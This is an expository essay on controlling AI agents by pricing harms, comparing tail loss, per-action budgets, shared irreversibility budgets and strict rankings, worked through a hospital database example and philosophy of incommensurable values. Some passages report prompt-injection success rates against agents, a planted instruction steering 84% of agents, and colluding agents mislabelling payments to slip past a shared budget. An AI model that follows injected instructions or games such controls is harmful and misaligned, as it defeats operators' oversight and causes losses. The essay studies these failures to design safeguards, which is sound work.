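| Value-at-risk at 99.9% | $400,000 | $700,000 | $725,000 |
| Tail loss, worst 1 in 1,000 moves | $3.24 million | $1.41 million | $1.29 million |

Route A has the lowest expected loss and value-at-risk of the three routes, but by far the highest tail loss. A $2 million cap on tail loss would block A and allow the other two. Route A's value-at-risk doesn't reflect the deaths because they occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 moves. It would still be $400,000 if each fatal failure killed a hundred patients.

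The tail size the operator chooses can also decide the ranking. If the tail is the worst 1% of moves, it consists of all the failures, so tail loss equals the total if the move fails, and A ranks best again. If the tail is smaller than about 0.7%, A ranks worst of the three. The operator should fix the tail size before seeing the results, so that nobody can choose it to favour a particular route.

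Tail loss matters most if one failure could ruin the operator or cause harm that nobody can repair, or if many moves could fail together. If the hospital system makes 10,000 similar moves a year and they fail independently, the losses roughly even out and expected loss is the better guide. Choosing C over A because of tail loss would then mean pricing deaths above the VSL.

Failures that happen together can also make the estimate of expected loss too low. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent. Attackers targeted 3% of the sessions, and in those each step was much more likely to do harm, the harm reached further, and the company could recover less of it. Multiplying the average probability, severity and blast radius gave an expected loss of $838 a session. The true average was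 higher, at $1,775, because the three factors were high in the same sessions. One session in 1,000 lost at least $373,084, and attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

The inputs are illustrative, so the dollar amounts don't describe any real company. But a hospital could easily make the same error by multiplying its average chance of failure by the average number of patients affected. Moves fail more often on busy days, when more patients depend on the database, so the hospital should calculate the loss for busy and quiet days separately and weight each by its probability.

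Tail loss is harder to estimate than an average because it depends on events that the operator has rarely or never seen, such as a death on route A, which would occur about once in 5,000 moves. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory to extrapolate from fairly bad losses to very bad ones. This can help with outage costs, which come in all sizes. It is less likely to help if the worst losses, such as a patient's death, have a different cause from the moderate ones.

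Some experimental evidence suggests that limiting the tail works better than limiting the average. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, describe a safety layer that samples several possible results of an agent's next step, scores the cost of each and averages the worst ones. If this average exceeds the remaining shared budget, the layer cancels the step and has the agent try another. They tested four models against two kinds of attack.

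| Share of attacks that succeeded | Instructions in the user's request | Instructions hidden in material the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% |
| Budget with an ordinary average | 79% | 47% |
| Budget with a tail average | 45% | 30% |

The layer was hardly better than no defence when its budget applied to the average of all results. Applying the budget to the average of the worst results may have worked better partly because that average is at least as high, which makes the same budget stricter. Even then, 30% to 45% of the attacks succeeded. The costs are also scores from rules and a language model rather than dollar amounts.

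### Charging each action to a budget

A cap on each action does not limit how many actions an agent takes. If the hospital makes 100 moves by route A, each one is within the $1 million cap, but there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail. A running cap deals with this by charging every action to a budget for the whole period.

Chen's system of reserve capital, which he calls the Actuarial Action Interface, is a running cap of this kind. In a companion paper, Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines the charge for an action as

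charge = risk if the agent acts − risk if it takes the safe default

The safe default is the milder action the system can substitute, such as a draft. The contract fixes it in advance so that an operator can't pick the default that gives the smallest charge. An action that lowers risk is free but doesn't earn a credit.

Nobody knows the exact charge beforehand, so the system quotes a reserve, which is an estimate plus a safety margin. It then applies a simple rule:

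act only if reserve ≤ remaining budget

new budget = remaining budget − reserve

An action's loss can exceed the reserve set aside for it. If the probabilities of this happening, summed over all actions, come to at most 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the total loss never exceeds the total reserve. The total reserve cannot exceed the starting budget, so the total loss then stays within the budget too.

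This protection greatly reduces the number of moves a budget allows. Suppose the hospital plans 100 moves by route A and divides the 5% equally, so that each reserve may have at most a 0.05% chance of falling short. A loss above $400,000 requires a death, which happens in only 0.02% of moves, so a reserve of $400,000 is enough. A $1 million budget then allows only two moves. If the system deducted the expected loss of $6,840 instead, the same budget would allow 146 moves, with about a 20% chance that their total cost would exceed $1 million.

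If the hospital planned more than 250 moves, each reserve would also have to cover a death. At $14.6 million per reserve, the budget would not cover a single move. The system deducts the full reserve even if nothing goes wrong, and it does not refund the unused part. Chen accepts that the budget can therefore run out sooner than the real losses require.

Chen measured how much capital the system needed in four environments before it released half of the agent's authority. Authority here means roughly the share of risky actions the agent may carry out, with more serious actions usually weighted more heavily.

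| Environment | Reserve units needed |
|---|---|
| Simulated customer refunds | 289 |
| Recorded retail support | 576 |
| Recorded airline support | 1,014 |
| Database changes | 6,457 |

The highest figure is 22 times the lowest, so an operator can't copy a budget from one kind of work to another. One passage in the paper puts the database figure above 8,000, which contradicts the paper's table and would widen the spread. The order makes sense because a refund has a limited size, while a deleted database table may be impossible to restore.

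In the database tests, a slightly higher budget also led to much more harm. With a budget of 6,250, the agents never carried out the most destructive action, and the average loss was $227. With a budget of 6,500, they carried it out in 53% of runs, and the average loss rose to $947, about the same as with no control. An operator should therefore check which additional actions a slightly higher budget would allow.

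The system has a serious gap for the hospital because it charges nothing for reading data. An agent could open all 120,000 records on route B without using any of its budget. Chen leaves the pricing of privacy to future work.

### When many agents share the risk

Separate budgets for each agent can fail if an operator runs many agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it could order, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of irrecoverable loss a day. Then the price of one supply jumped, which gave every agent a reason to buy at once.

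No agent broke its own limits, but together they exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. The problem grew with the number of agents:

| Number of agents | Loss with separate limits, as a multiple of tolerance |
|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 48 |

At 1,000 agents, the loss is about $12 million.

The proposed solution is an irreversibility budget, a shared account managed by software outside the agents' control. Before an order goes through, the software estimates how much the company would still lose after any refund or cancellation. It checks this charge against the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the whole company, and refuses the order if it would exceed any of them. When the charges were correct, no run exceeded the tolerance, and the average loss was about 0.48 times the tolerance for every number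 of agents tested.

Waiting for losses to appear worked less well. When an emergency stop halted all the agents once losses reached the tolerance, the final losses were 1.03 times the tolerance. When losses were reported 50 time steps late, they reached 2.2 times the tolerance. Stopping the agents could not reverse orders that had already gone through.

The shared budget let through all the routine orders before the price jump but only 14% of those during it, and then blocked ordinary work until the next period. A larger budget blocks less routine work but makes overspending more likely. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler doubled the budget without changing the tolerance, losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs.

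### Wrong prices and shared causes

The shared budget caps the total charges, which limits real losses only if the charges are right. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the correct charges, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. When they set the charges four times too high, the agents could carry out only 5% of their proposed orders by value. Setting charges too high is the safer error because the operator soon notices that work has nearly stopped, but doesn't notice that charges are too low until losses occur.

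The hospital's uncertainty about the price of a record is far greater than a factor of two. If it prices a record at $5 and the true harm is $50, its budget will allow ten times as much harm to privacy as it intended. The hospital should therefore use a price near the top of the plausible range when counting harm against the cap. It should use its best estimate when comparing routes, because a high price for every uncertain harm could push the agent toward a route that is worse overall.

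Correct prices for single actions can also add up to the wrong total. In another test, the company could recover an average of 75% of an order's value before the price jump, but only 25% after it. Losses then exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, although the account showed everything within budget. Raising the charges during the jump helped only if the software detected the jump almost immediately. With a delay of five time steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a delay of ten was no better than not detecting the jump at all.

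Shared causes are probably common among real agents. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and found that the outside action an agent took depended mostly on the task, not on the agent. In one benchmark, a single planted instruction led, on average, 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action. A hospital running 50 agents on the same model should not assume their mistakes are independent.

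An agent or attacker may also try to lower a charge by splitting an action into smaller ones or mislabelling it. When colluding agents falsely labelled final payments as refundable, losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs, so the software has to classify each action itself.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's way of setting charges would need changes to suit the hospital. They charge each order its value-at-risk at 95%. This works for purchases, which nearly always leave some loss, but each of the hospital's routes succeeds 99% of the time, so its 95% value-at-risk is zero. The agent could make any number of moves without using its budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler don't insist on value-at-risk, and note that tail loss has better mathematical properties for adding risks. If the charge were the tail loss over the worst 1 in 1,000 outcomes, a move by route A would use $3.24 million of the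 budget.

They also allow for harms that have no common unit, in which case the charge is a list and the operator would need a separate balance for each entry. Route A would use 0.02 from a budget for deaths, 40,000 from a budget for records and $200,000 from a budget for money. They did not test this version. Nagaraj and Lee go further and set a separate cap on tail loss for every kind of harm, because they believe no exchange rate between a customer's record and a dollar can be defended.

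## The objection that some harms have no price

Nagaraj and Lee refuse to set an exchange rate between a customer's record and a dollar. Their refusal is a modern version of the old objection that some harms have no price. If the objection is right, the hospital has been adding together harms that can't be added. But people can mean several different things by it, and some of these weaken the method far less than others.

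### Four claims that sound alike

The table applies four common versions of the objection to a leak of patient records and an outage.

| Claim | What it means for the leak and the outage |
|---|---|
| There is no common unit | No scale measures both, so nobody can say that the leak is three times as bad |
| Nobody could rank them | The leak is not worse than the outage, not less bad, and not equally bad |
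| Nobody should trade them | The leak may well be worse, but the hospital should not accept it to save money |
| The price is unknown | There is a correct exchange rate, but nobody has found it |

Philosophers have used "incommensurable" for the first three of these and for other ideas. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Ruth Chang (2013) recommends keeping the word for things that lack a common unit, and calling things "incomparable" if there is no ranking of them at all.

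Reiff (2013) distinguishes commensurability, which requires a common scale, from comparability, which requires only that things can be ranked. A hospital can rank a patient's death above the loss of a test file without saying how much worse the death is. An agent could therefore rank many harms that have no common unit, but it couldn't add them up.

Chang concludes that without a common unit, cost-benefit analysis does not measure values accurately. A government could not, for example, weigh the lives that a workplace safety rule saves against the cost of the equipment. She adds that Aristotle, who denied that money measures all value, hinted that a stipulated unit might still be good enough for practical purposes. That may be enough to justify using the VSL.

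Not knowing the price of a harm is not an objection to pricing it in principle. The range of $1 to $1,000 for an exposed record could mean that a correct price exists and nobody has measured it well, or that there is no correct price, so the range doesn't settle whether one exists.

### Neither worse nor equally bad

The best-known argument that some things can't be ranked against each other is the small-improvement argument, which comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes his example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

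The hospital's prices give a neat test case. At $5 a record, the leak of 40,000 records on route A costs $200,000, exactly as much as the outage. Suppose the hospital's ethics committee considers the two harms side by side and reasons as follows:

1. The leak is neither worse nor less bad than the $200,000 outage.
2. A $199,000 outage is less bad than a $200,000 outage.
3. The $199,000 outage is still not less bad than the leak.
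4. If the leak and the $200,000 outage were equally bad, the cheaper outage would have to be less bad than the leak. They are therefore not equally bad.

If the committee is right, no single price is correct, whether $5 or any other amount. Any fixed price makes the leak exactly as bad as an outage of some size, and a saving of one dollar would then be enough to determine the choice between them.

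Some philosophers reply that the committee doesn't know enough to say which harm was worse. That is plausible for leaked data, because the harm depends on who reads the records and what they do with them. It is less plausible if the committee has learned what happened to every patient and still can't decide.

Others, including John Broome, explain this by vagueness. "Bald" has borderline cases, and counting hairs does not resolve them. "Worse than" may have borderline cases too, so that it is neither true nor false that the leak is worse. This explanation needs few new assumptions, since everybody already accepts that ordinary words are vague.

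Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, proposes that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation beyond better, worse and equal. Her main argument works by small steps. A $1 billion outage is clearly worse than the leak, so the two are comparable. If the cost of the outage then falls by $1,000 at a time, it seems that no single step could make two comparable harms incomparable. The $200,000 outage must therefore also be comparable with the leak, and if it is not worse, less bad or equally bad, some fourth relation must hold.

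Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. The objection is serious because the plausibility of each small step is no evidence that thousands of them can safely be combined.

Whichever explanation is right, most comparisons can still be made. A $1,000 outage is less bad than the leak, and a $1 billion outage is worse. The small-improvement argument therefore supports a range of prices rather than no price. Research can narrow that range if the cause is ignorance, but it can't eliminate the range if the cause is vagueness or parity.

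A band of prices can let an agent reach a worse result through a series of allowed choices, which a single price would prevent. Suppose an agent may choose freely between two harms when neither is worse. It replaces a set-up that risks leaking 40,000 records with one that risks a $200,000 outage, and later replaces that with one that risks leaking 41,000 records. Both swaps were allowed, but the last set-up is plainly worse than the first. Broome argues that a person who chose the outage over the smaller leak has already chosen it over the larger one, and should stick to that choice or disown it. An agent could follow this rule if it kept a log of its choices, but it would be simpler for the operator to pick one price within the band and keep to it.

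The operator also has to tell the agent where the band is. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents that optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options. The hospital's agent will always find a lowest total, even when the committee would call the choice a toss-up. The hospital could have the agent calculate the total at both ends of the band and ask a person whenever the best route differs between them.

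### Comparable but not for sale

Many people who dislike putting a price on life object to treating a life as something that money can replace. They still have no trouble comparing lives with money. For example, they would give up a toaster to save a stranger.

Raz imagines someone being offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks that part of being capable of companionship is regarding it as incommensurable with money, so a person who thinks the offer is a question of price does not have that kind of relationship.

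Raz also observes that people object much more to direct exchanges than to indirect ones. *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang, 2001) gives the example of exposure to substances known to cause cancer. Most people would refuse a lump sum for it, but many accept a higher wage for a job that involves it. This is a difficulty for the value of a statistical life (VSL), because wage studies observe indirect exchanges, where danger is one of many features of a job. An operator that weighs patients' deaths against an outage is making a direct exchange. If Raz is right about the difference, the workers' choices do not show that anybody accepts the operator's trade.

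Chang doubts that incomparability explains the indignation. If friendship is incomparable with money, money is just as incomparable with friendship, so believing this does not amount to valuing friendship more. She thinks people find a close friendship "emphatically" better than money, meaning that it is better than a given sum and would remain better however large the sum grew. This need not hold for every friendship. She would rate a million dollars' worth of goods above a stiff, superficial friendship with the local butcher.

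This account fits how people talk about lives, but it is hard to apply to small risks. If no sum could offset a patient's death, it is unclear how any sum could offset a 1 in 100,000 chance of that death, and each of the hospital's routes carries some such chance. Yet people do accept such trades. In Chang's example, an emergency doctor who could save more lives by working 20 hours a day instead of 16 does not misjudge the value of life if she spends some of the extra hours on good meals.

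The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson explains the discomfort differently. She argues that some goods have a status rather than a weight. Someone who could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ask what she owed to each, not which was worth more. Anderson thinks a comparison of overall value is neither true nor false if it has no practical use.

Her view explains why $5 a record can seem offensive even if the amount is about right. The hospital owes its patients confidentiality, which is a duty rather than a cost. But a duty to every patient doesn't determine which route the hospital should take when all three could expose records. The hospital also has to consider whether 5,000 or 120,000 records would be exposed. Chang makes the related point that nearly any comparison can be useful in some situation. For example, a charity that can fund either a Bach concerto or a Picasso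 exhibition has to ask which has more artistic merit, even if the question sounds silly in the abstract.

Legal scholars have applied the objection to public policy. In the 1990s Cass Sunstein, later a co-author of the survey on what Americans would pay for privacy, argued that people value different things in different ways and that the law distorts these values if it forces them onto one scale. The law avoids this when it bans the sale of votes and kidneys, even though both would find buyers. Sunstein didn't conclude that reasoned choice between such goods was impossible, and he became a prominent defender of cost-benefit analysis. His two positions are compatible if a total is an aid to a decision rather than a measure of what everything in it is worth.

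In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argue that analysts wrongly treat the VSL as a price for life when it is a price for risk, and that nobody can buy the right to kill another person at any price. This is a strong argument against limiting an agent only by a budget. If the hospital's cap for the year were $20 million, an action certain to kill one patient would fall under the cap, because the death would count as $14.2 million. Defenders of the VSL would also reject this use, because the VSL is valid only for small risks. The hospital needs a separate rule against such actions, but it can still use the dollar total for risks of 1 in 100,000.

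### Every choice implies a price

Economists usually reply that a choice between saving money and preventing harm implies a price for the harm, even if nobody names one. Chang asks how Ford should have judged designs for its Pinto car if one saved $100 million but made deaths significantly more likely. Suppose that design would have caused ten more deaths. Ford would have valued avoiding each death at no more than $10 million if it chose the design, and at no less than $10 million if it rejected it.

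The hospital is in the same position. If it prices deaths at $14.2 million, choosing route A implies that a record is worth between $3.91 and $7.79, choosing B implies less, and choosing C implies more. Leaving the database where it is would also carry risks, so that choice would imply a price too.

If the hospital states its price instead of leaving it implied, patients can argue that it is too low, and the hospital can apply it consistently. Suppose the hospital spends $600,000 in March to protect 120,000 records, or $5 each, but refuses in June to spend $100,000 to protect 100,000 similar records, or $1 each. Six projects like June's would have protected 600,000 records for the same $600,000. This pair of decisions is a mistake even if privacy and money have no common unit.

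Refusing to price a harm can also mean leaving it out, as when the EPA stopped pricing the health benefits of cleaner air.

These are good reasons to state a price, but they don't show that records and dollars share a unit. A choice only narrows a price to a range, and that range depends on the other prices. If the hospital hasn't settled on a VSL, choosing route A is also consistent with $5 million per death and anything from $2.19 to $12 per record.

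A hospital might also choose route C without using any rate, because it has promised its patients to expose as few records as possible and would keep that promise at any cost. The choice implies a price above $7.79, but the hospital didn't use that figure to decide, and it is a poor guide to the hospital's next decision.

People's choices can suggest a precise exchange rate between harm and money when they have none. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person who must choose between options she cannot compare. She may choose at random and reverse her choice another day, so a system that learns from her preferences would classify her as irrational. Suppose the hospital's committee members pick the 40,000-record leak half the time and the $200,000 outage half the time. A model that assumes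 a common unit will treat the two as equally bad and output a price of $5 a record.

The hospital can test that conclusion by repeating the question with outages of $150,000 and $250,000. If the members consider a $200,000 outage exactly as bad as the leak, nearly all of them should prefer the $150,000 outage to the leak, and the leak to the $250,000 outage. If they still split about evenly, they have no rate as precise as $5. The hospital could not tell from the result whether the cause was ignorance, vagueness or incomparability, but it could roughly estimate the width of its band.

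### Risk as a set of safeguards

Nagaraj and Lee raise the objection specifically about AI agents in a preliminary paper of August 2026, which they wrote in a personal capacity rather than for the Federal Reserve. They start from bank capital, the funds a bank holds to absorb unexpected losses. They argue that capital works because a bank's losses have three features, and that the harm agents do has none of them.

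- **A common unit.** A bank's losses are all in money, so one reserve can cover their sum. An agent may leak data, misdirect a payment and break a rule in a single session.
- **Interchangeability.** A dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever it arises. An operator's protection consists of safeguards such as human review and backups, and it cannot use spare reviewers as backups.
- **Repair.** Later income can make good a loss of money, but nobody can take back a stolen dataset.

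They conclude that the risk of an agent should not be a number. Their measure is

ρ(X) = {m : X(m) ∈ A}

Here m is a combination of safeguards, X(m) is the harm that remains with those safeguards, and A is the range of outcomes the institution accepts. For an outcome to be in A, the tail loss on each harm dimension must be below a limit, and the probability of an irreversible catastrophe must be below a tolerance. The risk, ρ(X), is the set of all safeguard combinations that make the agent acceptable.

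As a simplified example, suppose a hospital will accept at most 0.01 expected deaths, 50,000 exposed records and $500,000 in outage costs per failure. It has three possible safeguards. Phoning patients halves the expected deaths, encryption cuts exposed records by 90%, and a standby server halves the cost of an outage.

| Route | Limit exceeded without safeguards | Acceptable combinations |
|---|---|---|
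| A | Deaths | All that include phone calls |
| B | Records | All that include encryption |
| C | Outage cost | All that include a standby server |

The hospital could not tell from route A's $684,000 total that it needs the phone calls, or that no amount of encryption can replace them.

Nagaraj and Lee's central theorem concerns harm that nobody can undo. They distinguish review, measures that reverse or contain damage, and prevention, which makes an action impossible. If an irreversible action costs at least θ and has probability p, then without prevention the tail loss over the worst share s of cases is at least

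θ × min(1, p ÷ s)

In the illustration, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.59% and s is 1%, which gives about $29,700. The simulation, in which most such actions cost more than the minimum, gives about $148,000. Both figures exceed the $2,500 limit, so no amount of review or reversal is enough, and the operator has to prevent the action.

The proof is sound given its assumptions, but its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that review cannot stop the irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result weakens if it can. In the simulation, review that stopped 90% of such actions would still leave a tail loss of about $14,800, and it would have to stop more than 98% to meet the limit. The theorem cannot establish whether a real hospital's reviewers are that good.

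The theorem also doesn't support the claim that some harms have no price, because every harm in it is in dollars. Nagaraj and Lee assert that no exchange rate between a record and a dollar is defensible, but they don't derive this from anything. Their point about interchangeability is correct, but it is about safeguards. Even with all losses in money, the first unit of review in their simulation reduces the tail of financial losses by $4,056 and the last by only $589. Irreversibility is a reason not to rely on a reserve for a harm, but an irreversible harm can still have a price, since a price need not be compensation and the VSL was never meant to compensate the dead.

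The remaining steps are value judgements, as Nagaraj and Lee largely accept. They suggest that the finance office set the limit for money, the privacy office set the limit for data, and a risk committee or the board decide any trade-off between the two. They also call the choice of risk measure a value judgement. This choice matters because, in their simulation, enough review and reversal brings value-at-risk below $2,500 but never brings tail loss below that amount.

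Nagaraj and Lee object that an exchange rate hides a value judgement inside a constant. This is a fair criticism of a price nobody has explained, but their own limits are also constants that depend on value judgements. One of these limits is 2.5 on an index of data exposure, and anyone who builds such an index must decide how many leaked email addresses count as much as one leaked diagnosis.

Their model even produces implied prices. Loosening the data limit by one unit saves 0.48 units of safeguard cost, while loosening the limit on compliance breaches by one unit saves 0.30. At the margin, the institution pays 1.6 times as much to avoid a unit of data exposure as a unit of compliance breach. These figures measure what safeguards cost, not how bad the harms are, so they would change if encryption became cheaper. But a board that thought compliance breaches were more serious could see from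 them that its limits were probably wrong.

### Who bears the loss, and who agreed to it

Even if every price were correct, a total would not show who bore the losses. The next table divides the hospital's totals between the hospital and its patients, using $14.2 million per death and $5 per record.

| Loss if the move fails | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $200,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
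| Patients | $484,000 | $671,000 | $81,800 |
| Total | $684,000 | $771,000 | $781,800 |

The hospital would rank the routes B, A, C, and the patients would rank them in reverse. A failure on route A costs the hospital $500,000 less than one on route C and costs the patients $402,200 more. Route A has the lower total cost because the hospital saves more than the patients lose.

Economists often defend this kind of reasoning by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers. The hospital could pay the patients $402,200 and still be $97,800 better off, but the total is the same if it pays them nothing. Chang connects the objection to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a benefit to one person does not make up for hardship to another.

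The defence is stronger if the same people gain and lose over time. Patients who use the hospital for years may gain more from its lower costs than they lose through its occasional failures, and might accept such a policy if asked. But a former patient whose records are still in the database bears the risk without sharing in the savings.

Consent also affects the prices themselves. The VSL comes from workers who accepted a risk, and some prices for data come from people who chose to sell. People who refused such offers do not affect the average, although a leak could harm them too.

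A total can also be low because the method puts a low price on the losses of the people harmed. This happens to elderly patients when the method prices years of life, and to poor patients when it prices lost wages. Ackerman and Heinzerling warn that cost-benefit analysis can reinforce existing inequality in this way. An agent that places a risk where it adds least to the total would do the same, even if no one intended it.

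The hospital can partly address the problem by reporting losses separately for each group and by asking a panel of patients in advance which risks they would accept. It could also give patients' losses extra weight, since the patients did not choose the risk. If a dollar of loss to patients counts as much as $1.25 of loss to the hospital, route C has the lowest total instead of route A. Wage studies and court awards don't help in choosing that weight, because it depends on what the hospital owes the people it puts at risk.

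## Separate limits, vetoes and strict rankings

An operator that doubts its exchange rates can control an agent without them by judging each row of the hospital's table in that row's own unit. Nobody then has to compare a patient's death with a sum of money. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that a single score is valid only if the objectives it combines are measurable, commensurable, stable across situations and legitimately tradeable. They would treat some other requirements as hard constraints, which no benefit elsewhere can offset, so a helpful answer would not make a privacy violation acceptable.

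### How each rule works

The simplest rule is a set of separate limits. The operator sets a maximum for each harm dimension and allows an action only if it respects all of them. For harms x₁, x₂ and x₃ with limits L₁, L₂ and L₃:

allow only if x₁ ≤ L₁ and x₂ ≤ L₂ and x₃ ≤ L₃

Each limit is a veto, because an action that exceeds any one of them is blocked. The rule does not rank the actions it allows, so the operator needs another way to choose among them. A common approach is to minimise one kind of harm and set limits on the others.

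If a job has several steps and the limits apply to the whole job, the agent has to track every dimension as it goes. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must take a short path through a narrow passage while limiting its exposure to a penalized area. A planner that keeps only the shortest path to each point discards slightly longer ones, so it may find no path within the limit even though one exists. A hospital agent could make the same mistake by choosing a quick first step that exposes 45,000 records, which leaves only 5,000 of a 50,000-record limit for the remaining steps.

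A severity table sorts each harm into grades, and the worst dimension sets the grade of the whole action:

grade = the highest of g₁(x₁), g₂(x₂) and g₃(x₃)

Here g₁(x₁) is the grade for the first harm, and so on. The grade usually determines who has to approve the action. The hospital might use this table, with grade 4 for anything higher:

| Grade | Expected deaths | Records exposed | Outage cost |
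|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 0.001 | Up to 5,000 | Up to $50,000 |
| 2 | Up to 0.01 | Up to 50,000 | Up to $500,000 |
| 3 | Up to 0.1 | Up to 500,000 | Up to $5 million |

The lexicographic rule, or strict ranking, compares actions on one dimension at a time. With deaths first, records second and money third, the agent follows these steps:

1. Keep the actions with the fewest expected deaths.
2. If more than one is left, keep those with the fewest exposed records.
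3. If more than one is still left, choose the one with the lowest outage cost.

A thresholded ranking moves on to the next dimension once a higher one is good enough. The operator sets a threshold tᵢ for each dimension and replaces each harm with its excess over the threshold:

excess = max(0, xᵢ − tᵢ)

The agent then applies the strict ranking to the excesses. All actions below a threshold tie at zero on that dimension, so the agent compares them on the next dimension. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to plan the movements of self-driving cars. Each plan is scored on how badly it breaks each rule, and it scores zero on any rule it obeys.

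### Verdicts on the three routes

In the earlier safeguards example, the hospital's limits per failure were 0.01 expected deaths, 50,000 records and $500,000 in outage costs. The table shows each harm as a multiple of its limit.

| | Deaths | Records | Outage cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | **2.0** | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Route B | 0.5 | **2.4** | 0.2 |
| Route C | 0.4 | 0.1 | **1.4** |

Each route exceeds one limit, so the hospital refuses all three. The severity table doesn't distinguish between them either, because each route has one harm in grade 3 and none in grade 4.

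A strict ranking with deaths first picks route C, and the agent never compares records or money. The ranking also picks C if records come first, but picks B if money comes first. No order picks route A, because A does not have the lowest figure on any dimension. When there are no ties, a strict ranking picks the action that is best on its top dimension, so it cannot pick a compromise that is second best on everything.

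The thresholded ranking also picks C if the limits serve as thresholds and deaths come first. Routes B and C tie on deaths, but B exceeds the records threshold by 70,000, which leaves only C. C's outage still costs $200,000 more than the limit, but the ranking always picks a route, whereas separate limits can reject all of them. A thresholded ranking can also pick a compromise. It would pick A if records came first, money second and deaths last.

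Adding up the harms at $14.2 million per death and $5 per record selects A, so the choice of rule matters here as much as the choice of prices.

Separate limits can also allow a compromise that no set of prices would choose. Suppose the hospital has three other options with the same number of expected deaths:

| | Records exposed | Outage cost |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | $1 million |
| Option 2 | 100,000 | $0 |
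| Option 3 | 60,000 | $600,000 |

Option 3 has a lower total than option 1 only if a record is priced below $6.67, and a lower total than option 2 only if a record is priced above $15. No price meets both conditions, so option 3 never has the lowest total. Limits of 70,000 records and $700,000 allow option 3 and rule out the other two. Razzaq and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of weighted sums, which miss some options that no other option beats on every dimension. So an operator that wants to avoid a very bad result on any one dimension has a reason to use limits even if it trusts its prices.

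### Limits imply prices

Limits look as though they avoid exchange rates, but they often contain them. Suppose the hospital's board thinks of each limit as the point at which a harm becomes unacceptable, so that reaching any of the three is equally serious. Then 0.01 expected deaths, 50,000 records and $500,000 are equally bad:

price of a death = $500,000 ÷ 0.01 = $50 million

price of a record = $500,000 ÷ 50,000 = $10

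The hospital's limits imply a price per death 3.5 times the value of a statistical life (VSL) it used in its total, and a price per record twice the $5 it used. If it kept the $500,000 limit for outages, the limits that match its original prices would be about 0.035 expected deaths and 100,000 records. Route B would still expose too many records, and C would still exceed the outage limit. The hospital would then allow only Route A, which meets all the limits and has the lowest total.

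These implied prices mean little if the limits have different purposes. The board may have chosen 50,000 records because it made a promise to patients, and $500,000 because the hospital's insurance covers that much. Working out the prices is still a useful check, because if the board can't explain why a death should count as much as a hundred $500,000 outages, it probably set each limit without considering the others.

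The severity table in the US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, ranks deaths and financial losses on the same scale. In revision E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the worst category covers any accident that could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. The threshold in the previous version, from 2000, was $1 million, so the revision made a death equivalent to a loss ten times as large. The 2012 foreword mentions the increase in dollar values in only one line.

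The current version is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is revision E with one set of changes. In May, the Department of the Air Force (2026) was still applying it in safety rules for a test centre. In 2024, a Department of Defense group was reviewing the standard and considering whether non-government standards could meet the department's needs.

The $10 million is the lower boundary of a category with no upper limit, so one death falls in the same category as a hundred, and a $10 million loss in the same category as a $10 billion one. It is therefore not a price for a life in the way that the VSL is. Fixed amounts also go out of date. A $10 million boundary in 2012 would have to be about $15.6 million now to keep up with the official VSL.

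The standard combines severity with probability to give a level of risk, which determines who may accept it. All three of the hospital's routes could kill a patient, so they are all in the worst severity category. The chance of a fatal failure is 0.02% per move on route A and 0.004% on route C. Both fall in the same example probability band in the standard, which runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The two routes therefore get the same level of risk from deaths, although A is five times as likely to kill somebody. Bands this wide are good enough for deciding who should review an action, but not for choosing between similar actions.

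### Why weights can't reproduce a strict ranking

An operator might try to build a strict ranking into an ordinary total by setting a very high price on a death. This works for the hospital's three routes. At $5 a record, any price above $25 million a death ranks them C, B, A, as does a strict ranking that puts deaths first.

Putting a very high price on death can't reproduce a strict ranking of deaths above money for every possible action. At $1 trillion a death, a difference of one billionth of an expected death is worth $1,000. The agent would accept that extra risk to save $1,001, which a strict ranking forbids. Raising the price makes such cases rarer but can't eliminate them, because at any finite price, money can outweigh a small enough difference in expected deaths.

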